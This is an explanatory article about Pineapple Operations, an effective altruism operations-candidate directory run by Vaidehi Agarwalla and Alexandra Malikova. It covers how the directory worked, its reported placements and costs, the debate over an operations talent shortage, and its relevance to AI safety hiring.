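# Pineapple Operations: Vaidehi Agarwalla's operations talent directory for effective altruism and AI safety

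## What is Pineapple Operations, and how does it work?

Pineapple Operations is a small, part-time project built around a public list of people who want operations work at organisations connected to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many organisations that work on AI safety grew out of EA or recruit from it. Candidates wrote their own entries, and employers searched the list and contacted anyone who looked promising. The project began as a free service for finding personal assistants. By October 2022 Vaidehi Agarwalla and Alexandra Malikova had taken it over, and that month they opened it to everyone looking for operations work. Most public information about it comes from the project's own posts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and the comments on them.

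### What "operations" means here

People in EA use the word "operations" more loosely than most employers do. Pineapple Operations' *Doing Ops in EA FAQ* (2022), which Malikova and Agarwalla wrote with help from operations staff at several organisations, defines it as "everything that supports the core work", so that other people are free to do that work. Malikova and Agarwalla concede that this isn't the normal meaning and that "administration" might be a better word. The EA Forum's page on *Operations* has much the same definition, taken from a 2018 article by Benjamin Todd and Roman Duda for the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

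The openings that the Pineapple team had seen in 2022 included operations manager, a post most common at small or new organisations. An operations manager might handle accounting, payroll, legal matters, fundraising and some marketing, act as a part-time assistant to the whole team, and take on other tasks as they arose. Narrower openings included office manager, recruiting coordinator, and roles in human resources, events, logistics and "special projects", which usually meant helping to start something new. Advertised salaries ran from about £35,000 to £75,000 in the UK and from $70,000 to $170,000 in San Francisco and Boston.

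Pineapple Operations warned applicants that two roles with the same title could involve very different work. It quoted Emily Thai, an operations manager at the climate charity Giving Green, whose job also included communications and research. This variation is awkward for anyone building a directory, because an employer can learn very little from the word "operations" alone about whether a candidate can do the accounts.

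Holly Morgan, the main author of the project's guide *PAs in EA* (2022), distinguishes two kinds of assistant. In her description, a personal assistant (PA) is typically self-employed and works remotely for five to ten hours a week per client, mostly on administration in the client's private life. An executive assistant (ExA) tends to be a full-time employee on site who supports the client's professional life. Morgan then uses "PA" for both, and her list of typical tasks covers both jobs. Some are routine, such as booking flights, checking visa rules, finding a cleaner and sorting the inbox. Others are closer to coaching, such as checking that the client has started work or standing behind them while they write an email they have been dreading.

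The two kinds of assistant also tended to be paid from different sources. Morgan reports that clients seemed to pay for most part-time work themselves, commonly at £20 to £40 an hour, whereas five public advertisements for full-time assistants in early 2022 offered starting salaries averaging £50,600. So a PA's client was often one busy person rather than an organisation with a hiring process, and the project started by serving these clients.

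### Who founded it

The earliest of the five posts that the EA Forum files under *Pineapple Operations* is *To PA or not to PA?*, published by the forum user eirine on 15 April 2022. By then, people had been asking Morgan for months to help them find assistants. According to her forum profile, Morgan was on the founding team of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011 and later helped run EA London, and she had also done PA work for several people in EA. Ronja Krischke, Jennifer Waldmann, Laura Pomarius and Alimi Salifou worked with her on the early version of Pineapple.

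Pablo, the user who created the forum's wiki entry on Pineapple Operations, first described it as a free service for people working on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things anyone can do now. Would-be assistants could fill in one form to appear in a public directory, or a different form to stay private and have the team consider them when somebody asked Pineapple for help with hiring. The private option required someone to read the forms and think about who might suit whom.

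On 13 October 2022, Pineapple Operations (2022) announced that Agarwalla and Malikova now ran the project and thanked "Holly Morgan and previous team members" for founding it. Morgan remained partly involved. Her guide to assistants came out under the Pineapple name twelve days later, and Agarwalla told a reader who thanked her for it that it was "all Holly + co's hard work".

On a copy of her forum profile, Agarwalla gives her title as "Founder @ Pineapple Ops", but the relaunch post, published under her own account, credits Morgan's team with founding it. She may mean the wider operations directory and not the assistant service that came before it, but she doesn't say so. The post is better evidence because it dates from the handover and directly describes who did what. By that account, Morgan and her colleagues founded Pineapple, and Agarwalla and Malikova rebuilt it.

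Agarwalla had worked in recruiting, consulting and marketing, and had been operations manager at Momentum, a fundraising software company, before moving to a product role there. In the Pineapple Operations FAQ, she explains that she had thought of herself as someone who "gets stuff done", so she expected operations to suit her, at least for several years. After the initial learning curve, the repetitive parts wore on her, and she found working apart from her colleagues isolating. She estimates that switching to product raised her performance from a B to an A. According to an older copy of her profile, she helped lead product at Momentum while running Pineapple, which she did as an unpaid volunteer. Malikova had been a project manager for an airline and a data analyst for New York's transit system.

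Neither Agarwalla nor Malikova now seems to be closely involved. Malikova writes in her profile that she "was" operations manager at Pineapple. In what looks like the latest version of her profile, Agarwalla says she is exploring new projects and doesn't mention Pineapple. A *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from*, which a user had posted on the forum by April 2025, includes several dozen sources but not Pineapple. The list is weak evidence, because its compiler put it together quickly for a grant application and asked readers for additions, but it is consistent with the two profiles.

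### How the directory worked

After the relaunch, anyone could fill in the sign-up form, and the team removed spam. Candidates listed the kinds of role they were open to, and Malikova wrote in a comment that the team also asked how many hours they had spent on EA in total. Some supplied references. To add new skills later, candidates had to email the team. The database held more than 100 candidates in October 2022 and more than 180 by the end of January 2023.

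Employers could look through the public list and write to candidates directly, without an introduction. According to the FAQ, employers running closed hiring rounds sometimes used the list. In a closed round, the employer approaches chosen candidates and doesn't advertise the job, so someone the employer hasn't heard of has no way to apply. This was probably the best reason for a person without connections to have an entry. The FAQ also suggests that people curious about operations could use the list to find someone who already did the work and ask them about it.

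Pineapple Operations said in the relaunch post that it lacked the capacity to offer personalised services or to vet candidates by checking their ability or references before recommending them. Agarwalla and Malikova called such help "potentially really valuable", especially for organisations with little capacity of their own. They said they had several potential clients for it and asked anyone with recruiting experience to get in touch. They described the database as a minimum viable product, meaning the simplest version that people can use.

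The October relaunch opened the project to every kind of operations candidate and dropped the matching help that Morgan's team had offered. An entry showed that someone wanted work and how they described themselves, but gave no assurance that they were good at it. Employers and candidates dealt with each other directly, so Agarwalla and Malikova heard about a hire only if someone told them, and the relaunch post includes a request to do so.

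### From search to hire

Pineapple did not vet candidates, so employers had to. Morgan explains in her guide how to vet candidates when hiring an assistant.

Before looking for an assistant, clients should think about which tasks they want to hand over, how many hours a week these will take, how much of the work someone could do remotely, how quickly they will want replies and what they are comfortable paying. They should also ask whether the assistant needs to know EA. If not, Morgan suggests trying an ordinary virtual-assistant agency, even though the guide comes from a project with its own list to promote.

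If familiarity with EA does matter, the steps go like this:

1. Search the candidate database for anyone promising.
2. Check their references, if they have given any.
3. Write to them, explaining what you are working on and what you are looking for.
4. Arrange a call. This is mainly to build some rapport, though it can double as an interview.
5. Run a trial, usually a paid one, such as a couple of weeks of working together or a few specific tasks.

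References are optional and the call is mostly social, so for many clients the trial would be the first real evidence of whether the person could do the job. But a trial takes time and money, which makes it a poor way to sort through dozens of names. One employer who commented on the January 2023 update screened candidates first. They and a colleague read through the available entries, sent a short task to several people, gave one of them a paid trial and then hired that person. They also recognised several names from an earlier job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an advantage that an employer new to EA would not have had.

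Morgan's advice also covers the period after hiring. The estimates she had collected of how long an assistant takes to become worth the effort ranged from no time at all to about four months. Many people in EA treated the work as a stepping stone to more senior roles, and a client who spends three months training an assistant gains little if the assistant leaves a month later. She therefore urged assistants to be honest with clients at the outset about how long they expected to stay.

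### What changed in January 2023

Three months after the relaunch, Vaidehi Agarwalla (2023) announced that candidates could now list themselves for marketing, communications and fundraising work. She reasoned that many EA organisations, especially smaller ones, already counted these skills as part of operations. The team had added the option to the sign-up form in December without announcing it, and about a dozen people had selected it. She also announced a "roles page" that let employers view candidates by type of role, which partly addressed the problem that "operations" covers both bookkeepers and event planners.

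The second addition was a list of fiscal sponsors for new projects. A fiscal sponsor is an established non-profit that takes a project under its own legal status, so that the project can receive donations and pay people without first setting up a charity. Early-stage projects often had trouble finding a sponsor, which can spare them much of the operations work they would otherwise have to hire for. Operations staff at other EA organisations recommended the sponsors on the list. As with the candidates, the Pineapple team had not vetted them, and Vaidehi told readers to do their own research on any sponsor they were considering.

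In the title of the same update, she also mentions a "private database" that she never explains in the text. It is probably something like the private form of April 2022, for people who didn't want their current employer to find them on a public list. But this is a guess, and the forum's *Pineapple Operations* page mentioned only a public database when Agarwalla last edited it, the day before the update came out.

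### Did it ever list jobs?

After its relaunch, Pineapple seems to have listed candidates but not vacancies. The roles page showed people sorted by the role they wanted, and the relaunch post offers a directory of candidates and rules out any other service. Morgan tells assistants looking for work to add an entry to Pineapple and to check the 80,000 Hours job board for public vacancies, which would be odd advice if Pineapple had run its own board. The only sign otherwise from this period is Vaidehi's January update, which asks readers to report any hires that came about "because of our job board". The phrase looks like a loose name for the candidate list.

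It is less clear whether Pineapple ran a list of vacancies in its founding period. *To PA or not to PA?* lists eight open positions, including a job with the start-up Encultured AI and one as PA to Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. It also links to a regularly updated list of operations vacancies in longtermism, with no indication of whether Morgan's team or someone else kept it. If Pineapple ever ran such a list, it was probably in this period, before Agarwalla and Malikova took over.

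## What hiring problem was it meant to solve?

Morgan's team and Agarwalla's team set out to solve different problems. In April 2022, Morgan's team believed that busy people in EA were losing time to tasks an assistant could do, and that more people in the movement should consider becoming assistants. Six months later, Agarwalla and Malikova wanted to make it quicker to find operations staff. A directory can speed up a search, but it helps much less when suitable people are scarce or don't want the jobs.

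### The case for assistants

In the earliest Pineapple post, the team reported that at least 92 people in EA had asked Morgan for help finding a personal assistant in the previous four months, even though plenty of ordinary agencies supply them. Most wanted about five hours a week. If all 92 had wanted that much, the work would have come to 460 hours a week, or about a dozen full-time jobs. The 92 were requests, not hires, and because Morgan's help was free, some of the people asking may not have been ready to pay for an assistant.

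The team guessed that a good full-time assistant generally makes a client about 10–100% more productive. A 10% gain is worth half a day a week. The team based this range on its own work as assistants to seven people and as "accountability partners" to seven others, checking that they did what they had planned.

This estimate is weak evidence. Those who made it were judging their own usefulness. They don't mention measuring anyone's output, and they had no comparison group of similar clients without an assistant. Half of their small sample had only an accountability partner. The estimate is also for full-time help, while the typical request was for five hours a week. The team called it a rough figure and asked readers how their own arrangements had gone, including any with agencies outside EA.

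One reader with experience of executive assistants replied that reader and assistant together were worth about 110–200% of the reader alone, which is the same range. Only a small part of the gain came from saving time on email. The reader worried less about missing something important, found it easier to say no, and could take on work that they would otherwise have dropped. They also suspected that small improvements bring disproportionate rewards in some fields. The best books, for example, get far more readers than slightly worse ones. This is the client's view of the benefits, but it is one person's guess.

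The team's first reason for hiring an assistant from within EA was trust, since an assistant may read a client's private email. It also argued that people in EA tend to share habits of work, such as blunt, detailed communication and revising their beliefs as evidence comes in, and that they already know the organisations, the jargon and many of the people. The team conceded that a newcomer could pick up this knowledge fairly easily, but doubted that people necessarily come to share a movement's values on the job. It also accepted that outsiders could do some of the tasks just as well.

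### A slow and scattered search

When Agarwalla and Malikova relaunched Pineapple Operations in October 2022, they said it aimed to "save both employers' and candidates' time". They gave no figures for how long searches took or how many jobs were unfilled.

Two people outside the project had described the problem in more detail that August. One managed recruiting for Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, but gave only her own views. The other had talked to about 20 people working on EA projects. Both had some connection to Pineapple, since they listed its PA directory among the places where candidates could advertise themselves and thanked Morgan for comments on a draft.

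In their account, employers mostly found candidates by asking one another for names. Open Philanthropy's recruiters received at least five such requests a month and often sent as many, but many requests lapsed when something more urgent came up. Candidates completed long applications for one organisation after another, often with several rounds of tests, and sometimes heard little about how close they had come to being hired. No single employer had much reason to assess dozens of strangers when it had only a few jobs to fill.

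The two recommended more coordination, including an up-to-date central list of candidates. Two months later Pineapple offered such a list for operations. The two also wanted someone to assess candidates on behalf of many employers. They suggested a shared application, in which a candidate applies or takes a test once and several organisations use the result. They thought operations would suit shared testing because its roles vary less between organisations than other roles do. Malikova and Agarwalla's warning about misleading job titles counts against this.

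Pineapple's list could save employers some of the asking around, but listed candidates still had to take each employer's test. The August proposal acknowledged that a mistake in a central assessment could shut someone out of many organisations at once, and that a central list would struggle to keep up as the community grew.

### What operations staff complained about

Agarwalla also had evidence from people already doing the work. Agarwalla and Dawn (2023), in *Some problems in operations at EA orgs*, summarise a brainstorm from April 2022 with operations staff from roughly eight to twelve organisations. The participants split into groups to list what was going wrong, chose the biggest problems, and then formed new groups to look for solutions. Four themes came out of it:

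- Organisations had poor systems for recording and sharing knowledge, and operations staff were too busy with emergencies to build better ones.
- Employers expected too much in too little time, and some expected staff to be always on call.
- Managers delegated badly. They gave people tasks they were overqualified for, such as refilling the drinks or "translating" emails for busier colleagues.
- Colleagues didn't respect operations work. Some staff never got invitations to retreats, and some heard about their work only when it went wrong.

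Many participants also said they had little say in strategy. Fewer complained about how hard it was to find candidates, how long hiring took, or how hard it was to find people on the US West Coast or in Oxford.

This doesn't prove that hiring was a minor problem. The sample overrepresented community-building organisations and, to a lesser degree, longtermist ones, and participants weren't asked to vote on every item. The tallies in *Some problems in operations at EA orgs* are also estimates. They count only two mentions of trouble finding candidates, three of a lack of appreciation and four of poor processes and systems, so one more participant could have changed the order.

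An earlier project had reached a similar conclusion, though. EA Norway won a grant in March 2019 to run a camp that would help EA organisations recruit operations staff. Chung, Evjen and Ljønes (2019), in *An update on Operations Camp 2019*, explain why they dropped the camp. They conducted nine interviews at eight organisations and sorted the answers into twelve challenges. They then asked 14 operations staff at a workshop to vote on which were most pressing, and got four more responses online. Recruitment wasn't among the top five, which according to Evjen and Ljønes were documenting policies and processes, keeping staff, finding time for strategy, sharing good practice between organisations, and culture.

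Chung and colleagues still thought recruitment mattered nearly as much as before, but they had come to see other problems as more urgent. When the project asked 16 staff in London that October about their priorities for the next six to twelve months, hiring was one of the main answers.

Both exercises relied on people who already had operations jobs. They know a lot about bad management but may know less about the candidates their employers never found, although some of them also run hiring. Still, the complaints about turnover are a problem for anyone building a directory, because a quicker search helps an organisation replace operations staff sooner but doesn't stop them from leaving.

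Agarwalla seems to have recognised this. In a comment under the brainstorm post, she wrote that poor delegation, unrealistic expectations and a lack of respect were "much harder to address", because they came from leadership and from how parts of the community saw operations. She wasn't sure what to do about them, but hoped the post would start conversations inside organisations. She also pointed to Pineapple's FAQ as a way to give candidates a more realistic picture. Participants in the brainstorm had similarly suggested guides for people to read before applying, so that fewer would leave.

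In its FAQ, Pineapple Operations warns that a job at a larger EA organisation may feel much like the same job anywhere else. One anonymous contributor at first regretted leaving their old employer because they were ordering supplies and managing projects and not using any "EA skills", but they ended up happy in the new job. Some teams worked ten or more hours a day, seven days a week. Emergencies could include a flood in the building or having ten days to set up a venue. Contract work could feel like an endless job trial, and Pineapple Operations advises contractors that a second project for the same employer may improve their chances of a permanent job less than the first.

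Amrit Sidhu-Brar, who ran operations at the Center on Long-Term Risk, had an easier time. He said he comfortably worked about 40 hours a week and took about five weeks off a year. But a candidate who reads all of this may well decide not to apply, so the FAQ could have made the pool of candidates smaller while improving the odds that those who still applied would stay in the job.

### Should employers have looked elsewhere?

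Some readers thought EA organisations had made the search hard for themselves. One commenter on the brainstorm post said that their unwillingness to hire outside EA was another bottleneck. The commenter hadn't found it hard to find good operations people elsewhere, and thought the typical person in EA preferred thinking about the big picture to carrying out plans.

*Operations management in high-impact organisations*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2018, gives the usual argument for hiring operations staff from within effective altruism (EA). 80,000 Hours accepts that outsiders can do some jobs, such as accounting or legal advice, but says that in its experience hiring them for operations usually hasn't worked out. It says they were more likely to leave. They also needed closer supervision if they didn't share the organisation's values, because some of their decisions depended on those values,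 such as how much legal risk to take over a visa. Not everyone 80,000 Hours interviewed thought that fit with EA mattered this much.

According to Eli Nathan in *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, many EA organisations had successfully hired operations staff from outside EA by January 2021. He saw this as a reason to be more sceptical that commitment to EA was important for these roles, especially at larger organisations, where one new person has less effect on the culture. But he pointed out that committed people will take low-status work that equally talented graduates refuse.

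Another reader of the brainstorm post argued that employers prefer insiders because they accept larger pay cuts. Suppose a charity needs someone whose skills would earn 80,000 in the private sector. Bob has those skills but cares only a little about the cause, so he would accept a 5% pay cut and cost 76,000. Alice could earn 100,000 elsewhere, but she cares a great deal and would accept a 30% cut, so she would cost 70,000. By hiring Alice, the charity gets a better-qualified person for less money, but she does work beneath her abilities. This invented example shows how a sensible hiring decision could produce the overqualified staff who complained in the brainstorm. A directory of people interested in EA would give employers more candidates like Alice.

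The complaint about senior roles was that the jobs themselves were unappealing. In July 2022 an anonymous manager with about nine years' experience wrote that EA organisations had approached them many times about posts such as chief operating officer, but that many of the job descriptions put them off. Some devoted more than half the role to setting up routine processes, and some amounted to doing whatever the existing leaders disliked. One hiring manager more or less told them that they would have no part in the biggest strategic decisions because they weren't technical.

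Someone involved in hiring for senior operations roles doubted that the problem was this common, and thought that some candidates were unreasonably opposed to repetitive work. They had spoken to about 60 applicants for a training programme, which was dull but necessary work. They also worried that a newcomer without much background in longtermism would give strategic advice that made little sense in context, and would have to accept being overruled. The anonymous manager answered that an organisation needs people who will challenge its assumptions.

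Both of them were relying only on personal experience. But if the manager was even partly right, good candidates were hearing about the jobs and turning them down, so a longer list of names wouldn't have filled those posts.

### Was there a shortage at all?

The idea of an "operations bottleneck" goes back to a 2017 survey by 80,000 Hours, in which leaders of EA organisations named the skills they most needed. For their own organisations, operations got 10 mentions, compared with 20 for generalist researchers and 15 for management. Administrators, assistants and office managers got another 10. The charity's 2018 article drew more people towards operations work, and by 2020 the charity had added a note that recent hiring rounds had gone well and that openings had become fewer and more competitive.

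In January 2022, someone working in policy asked on the EA Forum whether a lack of operations skills was still holding back valuable projects, as several senior people had told them. A manager at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said they had never seen a bottleneck. Around 2018, one of their openings at a different employer had drawn at least 50 applications worth looking at. By 2022, at Rethink Priorities, they regularly got more than 100, and the number of highly skilled candidates per round had gone from two or three to about ten. Some of the increase may be because Rethink Priorities was a more attractive place to work.

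Open Philanthropy's recruiting manager replied that she had seen the opposite. Over the past year, people had asked her for referrals for operations roles more than for any other kind, and she could easily think of ten or more organisations struggling to hire. 80,000 Hours thought the shortage might have worsened again after easing by early 2020. The manager at Rethink Priorities then revised their answer to accept that many organisations were having trouble.

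Location may explain much of the disagreement. Rethink Priorities hired remotely, while many of the struggling organisations wanted people in expensive places such as the San Francisco Bay Area. This fits the complaint in the brainstorm about Oxford and the West Coast. Seniority also mattered. A former operations worker at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley rated the need for junior project managers at 5 out of 10, managers at 8, and personal assistants and chiefs of staff at 9.

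That last rating supports Morgan's original focus on assistants but is less encouraging for the wider directory. The directory was probably most useful for finding junior people who could work anywhere, and they were already the easiest to hire. Experienced managers with good jobs have little reason to advertise on a public list. Senior operations roles are still hard to fill at organisations working on AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review*.

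## What did it achieve, and how was it received?

Pineapple Operations seems to have published results only once, for its first three months as a general operations directory. On 27 January 2023, Vaidehi Agarwalla reported that at least nine people had found full-time or part-time roles, and that at least four more had strong leads or had reached a late stage of an application. She called placements the project's main measure of impact.

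The count of nine could be too high or too low. The team relied on people to report hires, so it may have missed some. At first, it also didn't record how each hire came about, so someone in the database who got a job through an ordinary application could still count as a placement.

Nine hires from a list of more than 180 people is about one in 20. The rate may be low partly because the list had grown by roughly 80 people since October, so many candidates had had only a few weeks to hear from employers. More useful figures would be how many employers searched the list, how many candidates they contacted and how many of their vacancies they filled, but Agarwalla gave none of these. She said the team was "troubleshooting demand-supply issues" but didn't say what they were. With so many candidates and so few hires, the most likely problem is too few employers, though those who searched the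 list may also have wanted skills or locations that the candidates couldn't offer.

A reader asked whether the people hired were new to EA, and suggested defining "new" as never having had a full-time job at an organisation connected to it. Malikova could answer only in terms of the hours that candidates said they had spent on EA:

| Total time spent on EA | People hired |
|---|---|
| 5–20 hours | 1 |
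| 20–100 hours | 3 |
| More than 100 hours | 5 |

So most of those hired already knew the movement fairly well, but they hadn't necessarily worked in it. A hundred hours is two and a half weeks of full-time work, and someone could reach it with a reading group and a couple of conferences. Malikova didn't give the same breakdown for all 180 candidates, so it's impossible to tell whether employers were favouring insiders or hiring from a list full of them.

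Agarwalla and Malikova didn't break the placements down by cause or name the employers, so there is no count of how many of the nine, if any, went to work on AI safety.

### What a placement cost

Vaidehi Agarwalla first estimated the cost at about $420 per placement. Three days later, after the team rechecked its calculation in response to readers' questions, she raised the estimate to about $850. Most of the placements had turned out to be part-time. When a reader asked about this, Malikova replied that accounting for it roughly doubled the estimate.

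Neither of them published the total, but the two figures allow a rough estimate. Nine placements at $420 each come to $3,780. If the team got $850 by dividing the same total by the number of full-time jobs, the nine placements would equal about 4.5 full-time jobs. For example, they could have been two full-time hires and seven people working about 14 hours a week. This is an inference from rounded numbers. The team never published the hours for each role or said exactly what it counted to get $850.

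Agarwalla had already told a reader who was impressed by the $420 figure that it was probably too low. Besides the part-time roles, she pointed out that she hadn't counted her own unpaid time, which she guessed was about 20% of the hours the project paid for. In the update she admits that she hadn't tracked her hours strictly, so that guess may also be too low. She expected some roles to be much more valuable than others, but the team hadn't worked out how to judge their value. Some candidates would also have found a job anyway.

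She wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if the adjusted cost was two to three times the $420 estimate, or about $840 to $1,260. Correcting for part-time work alone raises the estimate to the bottom of that range. The table adds the other adjustments, assuming that the whole $3,780 was spent on paid hours and that Agarwalla's time was worth the same hourly rate. The one-in-three figure in the last row is only an illustration.

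| What the estimate allows for | Calculation | Cost per placement |
|---|---|---|
| Every hire counted equally | $3,780 ÷ 9 | $420 |
| Part-time hours | $3,780 ÷ 4.45 | $850 |
| Part-time hours and Agarwalla's unpaid time | $4,536 ÷ 4.45 | about $1,020 |
| The same, if one hire in three would have happened anyway | $4,536 ÷ 2.97 | about $1,530 |

Agarwalla's range holds only if no more than about a fifth of the hires would have happened without Pineapple. That seems optimistic, since the candidates were presumably applying for other jobs at the same time. However, the estimate included setup costs, and Agarwalla expected the cost per placement to fall because a list is cheap to maintain. She doesn't appear to have published a later figure showing whether it did.

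The impressed reader worked at Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and called $420 per placement "insanely good cost-effectiveness", provided that Pineapple took a significant part of the vetting burden off employers. Epoch was spending about $8,000 per new hire on evaluations.

Pineapple left all vetting to employers, so it didn't replace the work Epoch's $8,000 paid for, which was finding out whether applicants could do the job. Pineapple's few hundred dollars paid for a list of people who might be worth evaluating. An employer who found a candidate through Pineapple and tested them as thoroughly as Epoch did would still have to pay most of the $8,000, and would save money only by testing fewer people. Epoch's figure may also include researchers, who could be more expensive to assess than operations staff, and the reader didn't say whether Epoch had ever hired anyone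 through the list.

Even at $1,530, Pineapple would have been a cheap way to make introductions, since a single recruiter's fee or a few days of a manager's time could easily cost as much. But a comparison with a complete hiring process would also have to include the employer's own costs, which no one published.

### Would the hires have happened anyway?

The reader who asked about newcomers also asked what the team meant by a "placement". They wanted to know whether the employer had merely noticed the candidate's name on Pineapple first, or whether the team had asked if the candidate would have applied anyway or if the employer would have found them some other way.

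Malikova conceded that the team hadn't collected this information, but said it now did so through its feedback form. She did have some evidence that Pineapple had made a difference. Some people had been hired in closed rounds, which suggested to her that employers had found them mainly through the list. A few employers had also told the team that they had used the list to identify and narrow down candidates. But she said that this might apply to only a couple of the placements and that she was "not very certain".

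The evidence from closed rounds is good but limited, because without the directory the employer might have found the same person by asking around, or hired someone else who was just as good.

A commenter on *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a later forum post, questioned the value of career programmes in general. If a former fellow from one organisation's fellowship gets a research job at another, you'd have to know whether they would have got the job without the fellowship, and whether the employer could have hired someone else who would have done equally well, to know what the fellowship achieved. The commenter thought the value was unclear unless a field was very short of talent or needed skills that were hard to find.

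This is a bigger problem with some jobs than with others. If a remote junior role would have drawn a hundred applications anyway, the employer probably had a good second choice, but a client who soon needs a part-time assistant with a particular background may not have one. Malikova's answer covers only how employers found the people they hired, not who else they could have hired.

A hire that would have happened anyway can still be useful if it happens sooner. Pineapple Operations set out to save people time, which a count of placements doesn't measure. The best evidence on time is a comment on the January update from the employer who had hired an assistant. They had needed someone urgently and wanted a person who knew the EA community. They were pleasantly surprised by the number of talented people on the list and wrote that the process "took much less time than running an open hiring round".

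This is one satisfied employer's account, written soon after the hire, and it doesn't include how many hours they saved. Still, their description of the process makes the claim believable. They skipped advertising the job and sorting through a pile of applications, which are slow parts of an open hiring round, and kept the steps most useful for judging a candidate. It is impossible to know whether they missed someone better by not advertising.

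### How much attention did it get?

Apart from these questions, the published reactions were friendly. Vaidehi Agarwalla reported "a lot of positive feedback" from employers and candidates, including candidates who hadn't yet found work through the list, but she didn't quote any of it. Nobody in the comments on the update described a bad experience, but people who had listed themselves and heard nothing would have had little reason to comment, and they probably far outnumbered the people who got jobs.

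Few comments show how the project was received. The January update drew five, two of them from the team, and the relaunch post in October drew one comment and one reply. The forum user Linch congratulated the team and asked if it was considering a different fruit, such as "Orange Operations". Agarwalla answered, "Never! Pineapples forever! :)".

The EA Forum's page on the project lists five posts with scores from readers' votes. The relaunch got 41 points, the January update 47, the guide to assistants 57, the operations FAQ 77, and the founding team's post about becoming an assistant 105. Forum readers seem to have liked the advice more than the announcements, probably because the advice was useful to anyone curious about operations, not only to people who were hiring or looking for work. The scores don't show whether the directory worked.

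### Advertising and money

Vaidehi Agarwalla thought the project's main weakness was too little advertising. The team had made a push in November but let it drop over the next two months. She tentatively aimed to put out a reminder, an article or some other resource every three to six weeks, if the team had time. She didn't think the team had made any major mistakes so far.

Advertising to employers would probably have been more useful than advertising to candidates, since the directory already listed 20 candidates for every hire. Agarwalla planned to do both but didn't say how she would divide the effort.

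The other constraint was money. Agarwalla said the original budget had been about right, but the team had found more worthwhile ways to spend it than expected and would probably have to cut its hours or raise more. She was looking for about $10,000 to pay for collaborations and small experiments over the following year. The team had already started one smaller project, which she hoped would lead to more placements and promised to describe in a later update. The existing money would keep the directory going for about six months, until roughly the end of July 2023. She didn't say who had provided it.

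The $10,000 request was small, but it was more than two and a half times the $3,780 total implied by the first cost estimate. It also came at a bad time. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of EA's biggest donors, had collapsed in November 2022, a month after the relaunch. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the movement, was an obvious place for Pineapple to apply. Barnes and Zhang (2023) described the fund as "significantly funding constrained" in *June 2023*, a report on its grants. They expected it to miss out on about $3.5 million of worthwhile grants over the next six months if donations continued at their rate since FTX's collapse.

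The fund was still making grants, though. According to Barnes and Zhang, by early June 2023 it had recommended grants for 83 of the 194 applications it had evaluated that year (43%), compared with 51% the year before. The average grant was about $25,000. One student group received $10,000 for a one-day careers event in Birmingham, about twice what it had requested. So a request of Pineapple's size was realistic even then.

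It isn't clear whether Agarwalla applied, or whether she raised the money elsewhere. None of the grants that Barnes and Zhang describe went to Pineapple, but they describe only a small selection and refer readers to a public database for the rest.

### What happened after January 2023?

Agarwalla kept posting on the forum. She published the summary of the operations brainstorm in March 2023, and later wrote about how funding moves through EA and about pay and status in longtermist careers. Her posts up to September 2024 include no further Pineapple results, nothing more about the promised experiment and no notice that the project had closed. She did announce that the EA Hub, an older community website, was retiring, so she might well have announced Pineapple's closure too if it had happened. This is a small reason to think that Pineapple was still open at the time, or at least that nobody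 had formally decided to close it.

Agarwalla's profiles gave a similar impression for a while. The version above those posts says she runs Pineapple, as does a copy saved in May 2026, although people often leave old descriptions in their profiles. She had removed Pineapple from her profile by October 2026.

One other person mentioned the directory in 2026, a candidate who had spent six months applying for operations jobs. In a February forum post arguing for a shared application system, they said in passing that Pineapple maintains a database of operations candidates. They had good reason to look for such a list, and they described it in the present tense. But they also said they hadn't yet spoken to the organisations working on the problem, and they didn't report using Pineapple or hearing from an employer through it. They may have relied on the forum's own description, which Agarwalla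 last edited on 26 January 2023.

That description links to an official website that doesn't seem to appear in web searches. A small site can work without appearing in search results, so Pineapple may still be running. Its database may also be online but out of date, or Pineapple may have closed without an announcement.

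## Could a candidate directory ease AI safety's operations shortage today?

Employers in AI safety still report that operations jobs are hard to fill. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring across the field, has the most detail on why. In late April, its author gathered every post and document they could find from about the past three years. The review also draws on five interviews with senior operations professionals and conversations with several people in other jobs. The author hasn't published the interviews, so readers can't check the claims about senior staff, which rely most on them. The author had been involved in AI safety for only four months, though ten people gave feedback on the post.

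### Who is missing?

The reviewer considers operations jobs among the hardest to fill. Heads of operations and chiefs of staff are especially scarce, and an organisation that can't find one may be unable to take on more researchers. Employers usually want both long experience and a commitment to reducing the risks from AI, but most candidates have only one.

Employers already get enough applicants. Many openings for generalists seem to draw hundreds of people, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. The reviewer calls this anecdotal, but Good Structures' *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful*, from November 2025, gives a similar account by someone who had helped run several dozen hiring rounds for about 15 organisations. Hundreds or thousands of people applied for each job, yet employers were still often somewhat or moderately unhappy with the choice. The searches that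 kept failing were for leaders and recruiters.

Which candidates are suitable depends on the job. The reviewer distinguishes "hard ops", such as finance and legal work, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes or talent. Employers can typically hire an accountant from outside AI safety, but a programme manager usually needs to know the field. In a small organisation, almost every operations job requires some knowledge of the field.

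Some commenters thought employers were overlooking experienced people. They objected to the reviewer's claim that there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the AI safety community. (Fieldbuilders help a field grow, for example by running fellowships and advising on careers, so their work overlaps with operations.) One commenter pointed out that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is 130 years old and has chapters in every state. Labour, religious and health movements have organisers too. The commenter suggested that AI safety organisations were looking in the wrong places or were happy with the people they already had. The reviewer had told an earlier commenter that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no shared professional community and their job titles rarely include the word "fieldbuilding".

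This objection applies only partly to operations, since the reviewer already accepts that outsiders can do finance and legal work. But it fairly challenges the idea that programme managers must come from inside. A commenter on another forum post, *New talent is coming to AI safety*, complained that many employers ask for start-up experience when people can gain the same skills elsewhere. *Talent Program Manager*, a job advertisement from the AI governance research institute GovAI, includes operations leads among the experienced people the field most needs. GovAI says these people often lack knowledge of AI governance and a clear route into it.

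### Which jobs would a directory help to fill?

A directory makes people easier to find, but it doesn't improve their knowledge of AI safety, show whether they can do the job or create a vacancy for them. If an advertisement already attracts hundreds of unsuitable applicants, a list of similar people only adds more unsuitable candidates.

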